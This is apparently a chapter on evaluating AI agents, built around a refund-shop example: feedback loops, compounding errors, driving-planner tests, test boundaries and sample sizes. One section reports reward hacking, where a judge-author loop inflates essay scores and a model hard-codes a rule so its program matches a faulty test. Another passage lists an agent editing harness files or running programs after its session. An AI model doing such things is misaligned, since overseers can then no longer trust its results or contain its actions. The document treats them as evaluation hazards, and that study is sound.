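### The control diagram in hazard analysis

Safety engineers already use diagrams of this kind. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Leveson and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

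The control structure places each controller above the process it controls. Down arrows are control actions and up arrows are feedback. Each controller has a way of choosing actions and a *process model*, which is its picture of the state of what it controls. In the shop, the owner is at the top and sets the refund policy and reads reports. The agent is below the owner and controls payments. Its process model is whatever its context contains about the order.

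In these terms, the agent that made the double payment in the first section had a wrong process model. Its context still showed the refund as unpaid, so paying it again was the right action under that model.

STPA lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take an action the process needs, as when the agent refuses a refund the shop owes. It may take an action that causes harm, as with the second payment. It may act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example by paying before the customer returns the goods. An action that lasts for some time may stop too soon or go on too long, which would matter if the shop paid refunds in instalments. An evaluator can turn each of the four into a test case and use the diagram to see which arrows it needs. For example, no test can produce the double payment if the payment tool never reports back.

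STPA analyses a system, not a test of it, so the evaluator has to mark on the diagram which loops the test cuts. The diagram also starts from the control and feedback that the designers intended. It might omit the notes file, because nobody meant the agent to use that file to loosen the refund policy.

### When one tool can run any program

A list of tools is a fair guide to the arrows on the diagram as long as each tool does one thing. But the shop might add a tool that runs commands on a server so that the agent can do arithmetic. This single entry on the list adds an arrow to every file, database and network address that the tool's account can reach. The agent could then change an order record without using the payment tool, edit a file that the harness loads when it starts, schedule a program to run after the conversation ends, or leave a message for another agent in a shared folder.

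The number of possible feedback loops grows much faster than the number of tools. Four parts that all act on one another form 20 loops, and five such parts form 84. Few real systems have every possible connection, but a tool that runs arbitrary programs can add many of the missing ones.

For such a tool, the evaluator should draw the arrows from its permissions, meaning everything the program can read, write, start and connect to. Any unblocked route counts as an arrow, even if the agent has never used it. Blocking routes simplifies the diagram, but the test result then describes an agent with those routes blocked. If the shop later runs the agent with wider permissions, it will have loops that the test never ran.

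### How errors add up

In the simplest open-loop test of a long task, the model receives a correct history and produces the next step. If it gets 98 per cent of such steps right and errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without an error 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). It will complete a hundred steps without an error only 13 per cent of the time, and will make two errors on average.

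In a closed loop, an error becomes part of the history for the next step. Suppose that the error rate is 2 per cent until the first error and 10 per cent from then on. At step t, the chance that no error has happened yet is 0.98^(t−1), so the chance of an error at that step is

0.02 × 0.98^(t−1) + 0.10 × (1 − 0.98^(t−1)) = 0.10 − 0.08 × 0.98^(t−1)

Adding this up over a hundred steps gives 10 − 4 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 6.5 errors.

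| Steps | Runs without any error | Expected errors if the rate stays at 2% | Expected errors if it rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.0 | 6.5 |

A short test would hardly reveal the difference. A hundred runs of ten steps would produce about 27 errors instead of 20, and that gap could easily be due to chance. A grader that only counts perfect runs would not reveal the difference however long the runs were, because the first error comes just as late in both cases. But the difference matters to the shop if each error costs money.

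Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert such as a human driver (*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, 2010). The learner's error rate ε is the average chance that it departs from the expert's choice in situations the *expert* gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected cost over T steps is at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

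The bound grows with T² because one error can affect every later step. After leaving the expert's path, the learner may face situations where nobody has measured its error rate, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. If the chance of leaving the path is ε at each step, the extra cost is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2. (The T² bound is about twice as high because it allows for errors clustering at the start, where they can add the most cost.) With an ε of 0.001, this gives 0.055 over ten steps and 5.05 over a hundred, so a task ten times as long can have about ninety times the extra cost.

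An open-loop test on recorded conversations measures this ε, because the situations come from whoever handled the conversations at the time. The theorem gives only an upper limit, though, and a learner that can recover from its errors does much better. The total loss grows in proportion to T if an error never adds more than a fixed amount in later steps. In *COBALT*, a paper on training models to write programs, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) rely on a strict version of this condition called *one-step recoverability*. It holds if the best possible agent loses no more than one step's reward because of a bad action. They argue that programming qualifies, because a good enough programmer can write a correct program at the next attempt however bad the last one was.

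### Models that continue from their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether real models make more errors after earlier ones, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

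A long conversation might cause errors even if everything in it is correct. To separate this effect from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. After a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

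This is much like Ashby's way of finding arrows, described in the first section. An open-loop test was the right tool here because the goal was to measure one arrow, the effect of past errors on new ones. A test that used only correct histories would have missed it.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success instead of the most likely continuation of the text. It may also be that the model worked on each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Models without reasoning also did better when they saw only the most recent turns, though this works only if those turns contain everything the next step needs. The rise from 2 to 10 per cent is therefore only an example, and an evaluator has to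 measure the effect for each combination of model and harness.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that something similar happened in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent may also do that because it doesn't know how to do the task.

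In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied a loop closer to the refund agent's. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times under each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once.

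When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so the split itself does not explain the drop in the longer conversations. There, the models tended to guess at details the user had not yet given, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it.

A follow-up experiment comes close to isolating how much the earlier conversation lowers the model's score. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message and the model made a last attempt. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the single list, 59.1 over several turns, and 76.6 with the repetition at the end. On that last attempt, the model had all the information from the single list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. For GPT-4o-mini,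 the gap was about 18 points.

Scores also varied more between runs of the same instruction. Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores across these runs. In the longer conversations, the 90th percentile score was only 16 per cent lower, but the gap between the two more than doubled. An evaluator who runs each task once will therefore learn less about an agent that converses than about a model that answers a single message.

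These results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The simulated user was also unusual in that it always revealed everything eventually and rarely went off topic, which probably made the task easier. It gave out the information in very small pieces, which may have made the task harder, though two pieces were enough to produce the effect with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest, although reasoning had removed the effect in the adding task. Perhaps this is because a model that adds numbers can restart from the latest total, while here it needs details from throughout the conversation.

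### What tests of driving systems show

Self-driving car researchers have directly compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. In their open-loop tests, a planner (the program that chooses the car's path) receives a recorded scene and outputs a path for the next few seconds, but the car never drives it. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the path, and the planner continues from wherever the car ends up.

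The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop tests score the planner in situations an expert driver got into, not those the planner would have caused. They often penalise good paths that differ from the recorded one. They usually leave out the reactions of other road users and the consequences of breaking rules. Closed-loop scores depend on details of the simulator and of the software that steers the car. Only the first and third reasons come from the missing feedback loops. Better grading could fix the second, and the fourth is a reason not to treat closed-loop scores as the truth.

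*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on an open-loop test and a closed-loop test. The open-loop test, NAVSIM, scores a four-second path while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. The score combines measures such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, uses 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that reacts. The two tests ranked the planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), and only three of the 28 pairs of planners switched order.

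An older open-loop measure, the distance between the proposed path and the one a human drove, did much worse. In a separate set of seven planners, UniAD stayed closest to the human path and had the second-lowest closed-loop score. So an open-loop test can rank planners fairly well if it scores the right things.

It was a poor guide to absolute performance. The eight planners scored between 83 and 94 on NAVSIM and between 46 and 89 on Bench2Drive. UniAD got 83.4 in the first test but only 45.8 in the second, where it completed just 16 per cent of the routes without breaking a rule. (The two scales measure different things, but a reader who saw only the first figure would hardly expect the last.)

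Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining disagreement. One is that small deviations build up. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. The other is that recorded traffic can't react. A car that cuts in sharply may look safe if the driver behind sticks to a recorded path, whereas in a closed loop that driver might brake or swerve. A very cautious car also looks good against recorded traffic but may never find a gap in traffic that reacts.

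The study's main example is SafeDrive, which ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. It had the best safety scores, and the study attributes its drop to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by the study's own description, the version of Bench2Drive it used counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The same planner's score can also vary by about 5 points between closed-loop runs, and the top two planners, which swap places between the two rankings, are only about 6 points apart. The study is stronger evidence that the two tests broadly agree on rankings than for any particular explanation of why they sometimes differ.

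A test can also run one loop and cut the other. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator updates what the car observes as it moves, so the car has to deal with the results of its own steering, and small deviations can build up. But the other vehicles follow recorded paths and don't react to the car. The shop's replay test likewise runs the loop through the order records and cuts the one through the customer.

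### Loops that improve the wrong thing

If the feedback signal measures quality poorly, repeated feedback can raise the measured score while the work gets worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It can happen within a single episode, without any further training of the model, and it differs from an agent tampering with the grader.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, a second copy rewrote it, and the pair repeated this five times. Three human annotators graded each version by the same criteria without seeing the others. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

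When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the original judge was not simply too generous. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues think that a shared history leads the judge and the author, both copies of GPT-3.5, to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its essays did not fall at the end, so the GPT-3.5 numbers are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with a fresh judge is still useful, because an evaluator can give outputs from late in a loop to a grader that has not taken part in it and check whether the scores stay as high.

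Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models. A model wrote a program, saw one test that the program had failed, revised it, and went on like this for eight revisions. For 184 programming problems, the researchers swapped the expected results of two of the tests that the model could see, so that both became wrong. Hidden tests, which remained correct, decided the score. The percentage of correct programs changed as follows:

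| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After two revisions | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 51.2 |

An open-loop test would have recorded only the first column. GPT-5 moved back and forth, often undoing a bad change when the next test was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built on its bad changes. One faulty test counted zero as a prime number, and a model added a special rule to its program to match. Such crude fixes were rather rare. For most of the models, the most common failure was a program that had subtly shifted to solving a different problem.

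The design was harsh, because the models saw only four tests for each problem and two of them were wrong. A correct program passes all the correct tests, so any test it fails must be faulty. The feedback can then only push the model away from the right answer. This also shows the limits of one-step recoverability, since a good enough programmer could recover at any time, but a model that relies on the tests may not. Chen and colleagues list misleading feedback among the conditions that can prevent recovery.

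### When feedback corrects the agent

With correct tests, the same loop helps. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to revise programs. When all the tests were right, its success rate on 250 problems rose from 46.6 per cent at the first attempt to 56.9 per cent after eight revisions. On the problems with faulty tests, it fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent. The faulty set is a subset of the 250 problems and the starting rates are almost the same, so the quality of the feedback very probably made the difference. After further training that included faulty tests, the model's success rate on the faulty set rose from 47.7 to 50.5 per cent instead of falling, so an agent can learn to resist bad feedback.

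An open-loop test of the first attempt would therefore understate what this model can do when the feedback is good. In the refund shop example from the first section, customer complaints raised the number of good outcomes from 87 to 93, which is a small effect. On long tasks the effect can be very large. The agent that makes an error in 2 per cent of its steps completes a hundred steps without an error 13 per cent of the time. If feedback lets it find and repair four out of five errors before they do harm, only 0.4 per cent of its steps end in a lasting error, and it completes a hundred steps without a lasting error 67 per cent of the time.

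An evaluator can't treat an open-loop result as a cautious estimate, because it is too high if errors cause further errors and too low if the agent can correct them. Both can happen with the same agent.

### When an open-loop test is enough

Some agents have no loop that matters to the claim. If the shop used its model only to sort incoming requests by subject, and kept no memory between requests, nothing the model produced would affect its later inputs within the period of interest. A set of old requests with known answers would then be a good test. Such a test also works if the claim concerns a single step, such as whether the model makes the right decision given the order, the policy and the complaint.

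An open-loop test may also be enough to rank agents if someone has checked it against a closed-loop test on similar systems. Wang and colleagues cite a study by the self-driving car company Waymo in which open-loop and closed-loop results followed a regular relationship within one family of models but not between families. Open-loop tests are therefore more reliable for comparing versions of one agent than for comparing agents of different designs. The survey of driving systems recommends using both kinds of test for any firm claim.

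In other cases the evaluator needs evidence that errors stay independent, which a fairly small closed-loop sample can provide. The evaluator runs the agent on some long tasks and compares the error rate before the first error with the rate after it. If the rate before the first error is 2 per cent, a hundred runs of 20 steps will contain about 340 steps after a first error. About seven of those steps will be wrong if errors are independent, but about 34 will be wrong if the rate rises to 10 per cent, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

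A higher error rate after the first error does not prove that the first error caused the increase, because hard tasks produce both early and late errors. To test whether it did, the evaluator can insert a mistake into the history of a run that was going well, as Sinha and colleagues did, and compare it with the same run without the mistake. If the agent does equally well in both, an open-loop test is probably safe for this loop, though it still can't show how customers would have reacted.

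## Testing whether the boundary encloses enough

A diagram of the feedback loops shows which outside factors could affect the agent, but not whether they matter. The shop's diagram might include the bank's fraud filter, the courier's tracking page and the load on the model provider's servers. No test can reproduce everything, so the evaluator has to decide what is safe to leave out. Systems theory has a formal criterion for this decision. Nobody can calculate it for a real agent, but it leads to an experiment evaluators can run.

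### The criterion

*A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides the environment of a *system of interest* into an *inner environment* and an *outer environment*. The system of interest and its inner environment together form the *context system*. For an evaluator, the system of interest is the system under test, the inner environment is the part of the environment that the evaluator reproduces, and the outer environment is the rest. If the shop's evaluator tests the agent with working copies of the order records and the payment tool, and with a simulated customer, these three make up the inner environment. The bank, the courier and the real customers belong to the outer environment.

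The test therefore has a second boundary, which lies outside the system boundary and surrounds the context system. This outer boundary is the one that may enclose too little.

The stricter of the paper's two conditions is *functional closure*. A context system is functionally closed if a minimal set of inputs and outputs accounts for its behaviour, no other input from the outer environment influences it, and none of its other outputs influences the outer environment. A refund agent would come close to meeting this condition if it ran on a sealed-off server, read requests from one file and wrote decisions to another.

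*Informational closure* allows more to cross the boundary, but defining it requires a measure of information. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The *mutual information* between two things is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. A perfectly reliable report of the toss provides one bit of information about it, while the day's weather provides none. *Conditional* mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average, for somebody who already knows a third.

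Let S be the present state of the context system, S' its next state, and E the present state of the outer environment. The context system has informational closure if

I(S'; E | S) = 0

This expresses in symbols the condition from the first section, that information from outside the boundary doesn't improve a prediction made from the present state inside it. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced the condition in 2006. According to *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014), the loose idea is that one can describe a closed system without mentioning its environment.

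In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use the same quantity to measure how far a system is from closure. They want to find the boundaries of living individuals from measurements alone, even for an ant colony, whose members are not physically joined. They point out that the environment can still influence a closed system, as long as the system's present state already predicts that influence.

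### Three examples with two-valued states

Suppose the harness sends amounts in either euros or cents, the payment provider reads them as either euros or cents, and a payment goes wrong exactly when the two settings differ. Let S be the harness's setting, E the provider's setting, and S' whether the payment goes wrong, so S' is the exclusive or (XOR) of S and E. If the settings are independent and each is equally likely to be euros or cents, half the payments go wrong when the provider reads euros, and half go wrong when it reads cents. An evaluator who compares only these two rates will conclude that the provider's setting makes no difference, but someone who also knows the harness's setting can predict every error. So I(S'; E) is 0, while I(S'; E | S) is 1 bit.

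In another case, the harness holds a copy of the refund policy and reloads it from the shop's website after every request, so S' is a copy of E. The evaluator runs half the tests with last year's policy and half with this year's, using the same version in the harness and on the test website each time. E then always equals S, so checking the website adds no information about S', and closure holds. In use, the shop may edit its website at any time. If the site and the harness's copy vary independently, the next policy can be predicted only from the site, and the leak is a full bit. The system is connected to the website in the same way in both situations, so closure depends on the conditions as well as on the system. An outside element that never varies during a test will always seem harmless, however strong its influence.

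A system can also reach this kind of closure by learning to predict its environment. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) analyse this closure in a process that infers the distribution of its data. For example, the refund agent might note that the bank's website is down on Sunday nights. Its notes can replace information from the bank only until the bank changes its schedule.

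Finally, suppose the agent tells a courier to collect returned goods and receives no information back. If it gives the wrong address, a van goes to a stranger's house, but the criterion is still met. To detect outgoing effects like this, the evaluator must also test the reverse direction by checking whether the agent's state S helps predict the next state of the outer environment, E', given its current state E. It does if I(E'; S | E) is above zero. Measuring information can't protect the stranger, however, so that problem has to be solved separately.

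| Example | What E alone reveals about S' | What E adds once S is known |
|---|---|---|
| Euros and cents | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Policy, during the test | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Policy, in use | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Courier (each request unrelated to the last) | 0 bits | 0 bits |

### Two claims that do not hold as stated

Shadab and colleagues also express functional closure in information-theoretic terms as I(S'; E) = 0. This version omits outgoing effects, which their original condition covers, and two of the claims they connect with it are wrong as stated.

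They conclude that functional closure is a special form of informational closure, so every functionally closed system should also be informationally closed. The euros and cents example contradicts this, because I(S'; E) is 0 but I(S'; E | S) is not. The claim is true if functional closure means that nothing outside the system influences its next state. The error comes from translating functional closure into I(S'; E) = 0, which leaves out S.

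They also claim that if a system is functionally closed, all the information in its next state comes from its present state, which would leave no uncertainty about what happens next. But their proof assumes this instead of deriving it, and it fails for any model that samples its outputs, meaning that it picks each word at random from a range of likely ones. Suppose the agent pays 90 per cent of the time when it meets a certain borderline request and refuses the other 10 per cent, with no influence from outside. By their definition it is functionally closed, but about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The claim holds only for deterministic systems. (They say themselves, later in the paper, that informational closure does not require complete predictability.)

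The evaluator has to compare many runs under each condition, because two runs that end differently are not evidence of a leak. The evaluator should also count the source of randomness as part of the context system. Otherwise, the random number generator's state will help to predict the agent's next move, and closure will fail for an uninteresting reason.

### Changing one thing outside the test

Nobody can estimate I(S'; E | S) for an agent just by watching it. The state S includes every word in the context, so the same state hardly ever occurs twice. But an evaluator can save a state, copy it and start as many runs from it as necessary:

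1. Choose one outside element and two settings that it could plausibly take in use.
2. Start the runs under both settings from the same saved states, and mix them in random order, so that the setting does not coincide with the time of day.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the grader.
4. Compare the results, and do so separately for any inside state that might interact with the element. In the euros-and-cents case, only this separate comparison would reveal the problem.
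5. Ask whether a difference as large as the data allow could alter the decision. If it could, widen the boundary to take the element in.

This is Ashby's hold-and-vary procedure, applied across the boundary of the test. Intervening is important because, as Ay and Polani (2006) observe, the usual measures of information flow are essentially correlations. An evaluator who only watched the policy test would miss the dependence, but would find it by changing the website and leaving the harness's copy alone.

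Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of this kind. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out computing tasks through a command line. Each task runs in a container, a walled-off share of a computer with limits on its memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same and compared six levels of resources, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit at all. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

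Most of the gain in success came when agents had more than three times the recommended resources. Between the recommended level and three times that level, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks, but success rates did not clearly differ (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra memory also let agents use memory-intensive methods. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard packages, which under tight limits used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

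Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. This is in effect a perturbation test of how much of the computer's behaviour the evaluator can ignore. Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours and sets resources at levels that should not affect the final scores. Its rules also require new runs after any change to the agent's environment. The engineer who devised the method also ran the calibration for version 4.0, so Terminal-Bench's use of it is not an independent check.

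A boundary that encloses enough for one agent may not enclose enough for another. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reran two programming benchmarks after restricting access to each project's version history and to the internet, where agents might find existing solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions changed the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point and that of Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points, according to Cursor's own figures. Cursor restricted both routes at once, so these figures don't separate their effects. An evaluator who had tested only the older model would have concluded that the routes hardly mattered, so evaluators should repeat the perturbation test whenever the model or harness changes.

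### How many runs it takes

Small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose the agent settles 70 per cent of requests without help from staff, and the evaluator wants to know whether a stricter fraud filter at the bank would lower this to 65 per cent. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent runs needed under each setting is about

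7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen error rates. Here that is 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 runs a side.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% and 67% | 3,760 |

With 100 runs in each setting, the evaluator would detect a fall in the success rate from 70 to 65 per cent only about 12 per cent of the time. Even if the two settings produced the same success rate, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of about 13 points in either direction. A report that "the fraud filter had no significant effect" would therefore be very weak evidence that it had no effect. Likewise, Anthropic's p-value of 0.40 does not prove that there was no difference.

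The decision determines how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect. If the shop will use the agent as long as it settles at least 60 per cent of requests, a fall from 70 to 65 per cent would not change the decision. The evaluator can then look for a fall of 10 points, which takes about 350 runs a side.

Running the same requests under both settings can also save money. Two independent runs with success rates of 70 and 65 per cent end differently 44 per cent of the time. If only 15 per cent of requests end differently under the two settings, about 460 pairs of runs are enough to detect the 5-point fall. Repeating a few requests many times is not a substitute for testing more requests, because fourteen runs of one request mostly show how the agent handles that request.

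### How far to widen the boundary

Shadab and colleagues accept the objection that only the universe as a whole is fully closed, and treat closure as a useful approximation, like those engineers make in thermodynamics. For an evaluator, the remaining outside influence only has to be too small to change the decision. The number of bits is a poor guide to whether it is small enough. If the payment provider has a serious fault on one day in a thousand, knowing whether today is such a day gives at most 0.011 bits per day on average, yet on that day the agent might pay every customer twice. The evaluator should state the tolerable difference in money or errors, and test rare faults by causing them deliberately.

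Testing a system boundary is useful even though Shadab and colleagues also call such boundaries "subjective and fluid". Two evaluators who disagree about where to draw the line can still run the same experiment and find out whether the fraud filter changes the success rate. They also have to agree on a period of time. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities they look for may disappear over very short or very long intervals.

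The most serious objection is that widening the boundary can make matters worse. Let Δ be the element that the evaluator takes in, Δ' its next state and E₂ whatever remains outside. Krakauer and colleagues show that

new leak = old leak − I(S'; Δ | S) + I(Δ'; E₂ | S, S', Δ)

The term after the minus sign is the influence that used to cross the boundary and is now inside it. The last term is the influence that the remaining environment has on the new element. Widening the boundary helps only if the first of these is larger than the second. If the shop's evaluator replaces the simulated customer with real people, the test includes how people actually answer the agent. But their answers depend on what a friend advised, whether a parcel came that morning and what they have read about the shop, and all of this can now affect the test. Krakauer and colleagues also show that the information a system's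 present state carries about its next state never falls as the system grows, so an evaluator can't use a drop in this quantity to decide when to stop widening the boundary.

Widening the boundary also gives the evaluator less control. Nobody can return real customers to a saved state, so the perturbation test becomes harder to run. Anthropic saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers that run the model, though it did not measure this formally. A model's developer can reserve machines for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. If including an element is impractical, the evaluator can instead narrow the claim, for example to "70 per cent with the fraud filter at its normal setting".

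### Core and periphery

Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, doubt that engineers can rely on fixed boundaries inside AI systems. Engineers usually test the parts and the connections between them, and infer that the whole will work. This inference is safe only if a part's outputs don't affect its inputs, but an AI system affects its own inputs through its environment. The paper therefore divides a system into a *core*, the elements of its inputs and outputs that are identical at two chosen times, and a *periphery*, the elements that differ.

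The proposal builds on Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which limits how well one system can control another. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the available responses. Suppose the shop receives eight equally common kinds of complaint, which is 3 bits, and the agent can only pay or refuse, which is 1 bit. If each response leads to a different outcome for each kind of complaint, the outcomes have at least 2 bits of variety, as much as four equally common outcomes. Cody and colleagues want engineers to ask whether a system responds to changes in its environment with its stable parts or its changing ones.

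In a loose application to the refund agent, the weights and the harness's code would belong to the core over a typical month, and the notes file would belong to the periphery. An evaluator might then test the core once and retest the periphery often. That would save a lot of work if it were reliable, but the 2022 paper is purely theoretical. Its successor, *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025), contains one experiment on an engineered system. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a set with ten classes and retrained it on a similar set with a hundred. At least three of the layers they measured changed little during retraining, while the middle layers changed a lot.

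This is weak support, because it would have been surprising if every layer had changed equally. The experiment also replaces the definition's "identical" with "changed little", without saying how little is enough. The paper states that it neither aimed to assess practical usefulness nor attempted to put the idea into operation. Neither paper tests the idea on an agent that uses tools, or checks whether test results for a core remain valid when the periphery changes. There is reason to doubt that they would. The harness's setting for euros may stay the same for years, which would put it in the core, but it would still cause an error in every payment once the provider switches to cents.

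### Who and what the boundary leaves out

A prediction test can't determine which outcomes the evaluator should predict. If the test records only payments and complaints, its boundary may include everything that affects them and still miss a customer who was owed a refund but gave up after one refusal.

HZ's *Critical Systems Heuristics* quotes the American systems theorist C. West Churchman's remark that a systems approach begins with seeing the world through somebody else's eyes. His ideas inspired the method of *boundary critique*. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich argues that every claim depends on *boundary judgments* about which facts and values count as relevant. Moving the boundary brings in new facts, which may change what people value and, in turn, where they think the boundary should be. Ulrich offers twelve questions about a plan's motivation,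 the power and knowledge behind it, and its legitimacy. People answer each question both for how things are and for how they ought to be, and any gap between the two answers points to a boundary that needs discussion. Evaluators of social programmes already use the method, which BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* presents as a way to expose hidden disagreements about boundaries.

Two of the questions are especially useful to the refund shop. One concerns who is, or ought to be, "witness to the interests of those affected but not involved". Nobody now speaks for customers who give up. The shop's figure rose from 87 good outcomes to 93 because all six wrongly refused customers complained. If only three had complained, the figure would have been 90, and the shop would have kept money it owed the other three. Ideally, a consumer adviser might review refusals that drew no complaint,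 and some of the simulated customers would give up after one refusal.

The other question is what counts, and what should count, as relevant knowledge. At present the evaluator relies on the written policy and a hundred past requests. An accounts clerk may know that the payment provider reports false failures mainly in the week before Christmas, when none of those requests came in. With that knowledge, the evaluator could add a perturbation test they would not otherwise have thought of, with the rate of false failures set to its Christmas level.

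Ulrich denies that any method can identify the right boundary. He considers the final choice a question of legitimacy, to be settled democratically, and holds that experts and ordinary people discuss it as equals. That is plausible for the question of whose losses should count, but not for whether the fraud filter changes the agent's success rate, which an experiment can answer. A shop also has no democratic procedure, so its owner will probably decide. The owner gains from refusals that nobody contests, which is a good reason to have somebody else choose which customers the test includes.

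## Choosing live, recorded or simulated tools and users

For each part of the system included in a test, the evaluator can use the real service, a working copy, a recording of past responses, a language model that imitates the part, or a *stub*, which returns the same fixed answer whatever the agent does. This choice determines which feedback loops run, so a test can include a part and still break the loop through it.

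### Five ways to represent a part

If the evaluator connects the refund agent's payment tool to the live service, real money moves. A working copy of the service keeps its own accounts, so a payment changes a balance that the agent can read afterwards. A recording returns the live service's earlier response to the same request. A language model can make up a response to any request, but it may contradict a payment it confirmed five messages earlier. A stub returns "paid" every time.

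| Representation | Loops it runs | Main cost | Repeatability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | All of them, if the test lasts long enough | Fees and real consequences | Poor, because the service changes | Scores drift, or the test does harm |
| Working copy | Those through the state it stores | Building it and keeping it up to date | High, if the evaluator can restore a saved state | It differs from the original in a way nobody noticed |
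| Recording | Only those that follow the recorded path | Little, once it exists | Exact, as long as the agent makes recorded requests | It has no answer to a new request, or an outdated one |
| Language model | Those the model keeps track of | Model calls and checks against reality | Moderate, since the wording varies from run to run | Its answers are plausible but wrong |
| Stub | None | Almost nothing | Exact | It hides whatever the real part would have done |

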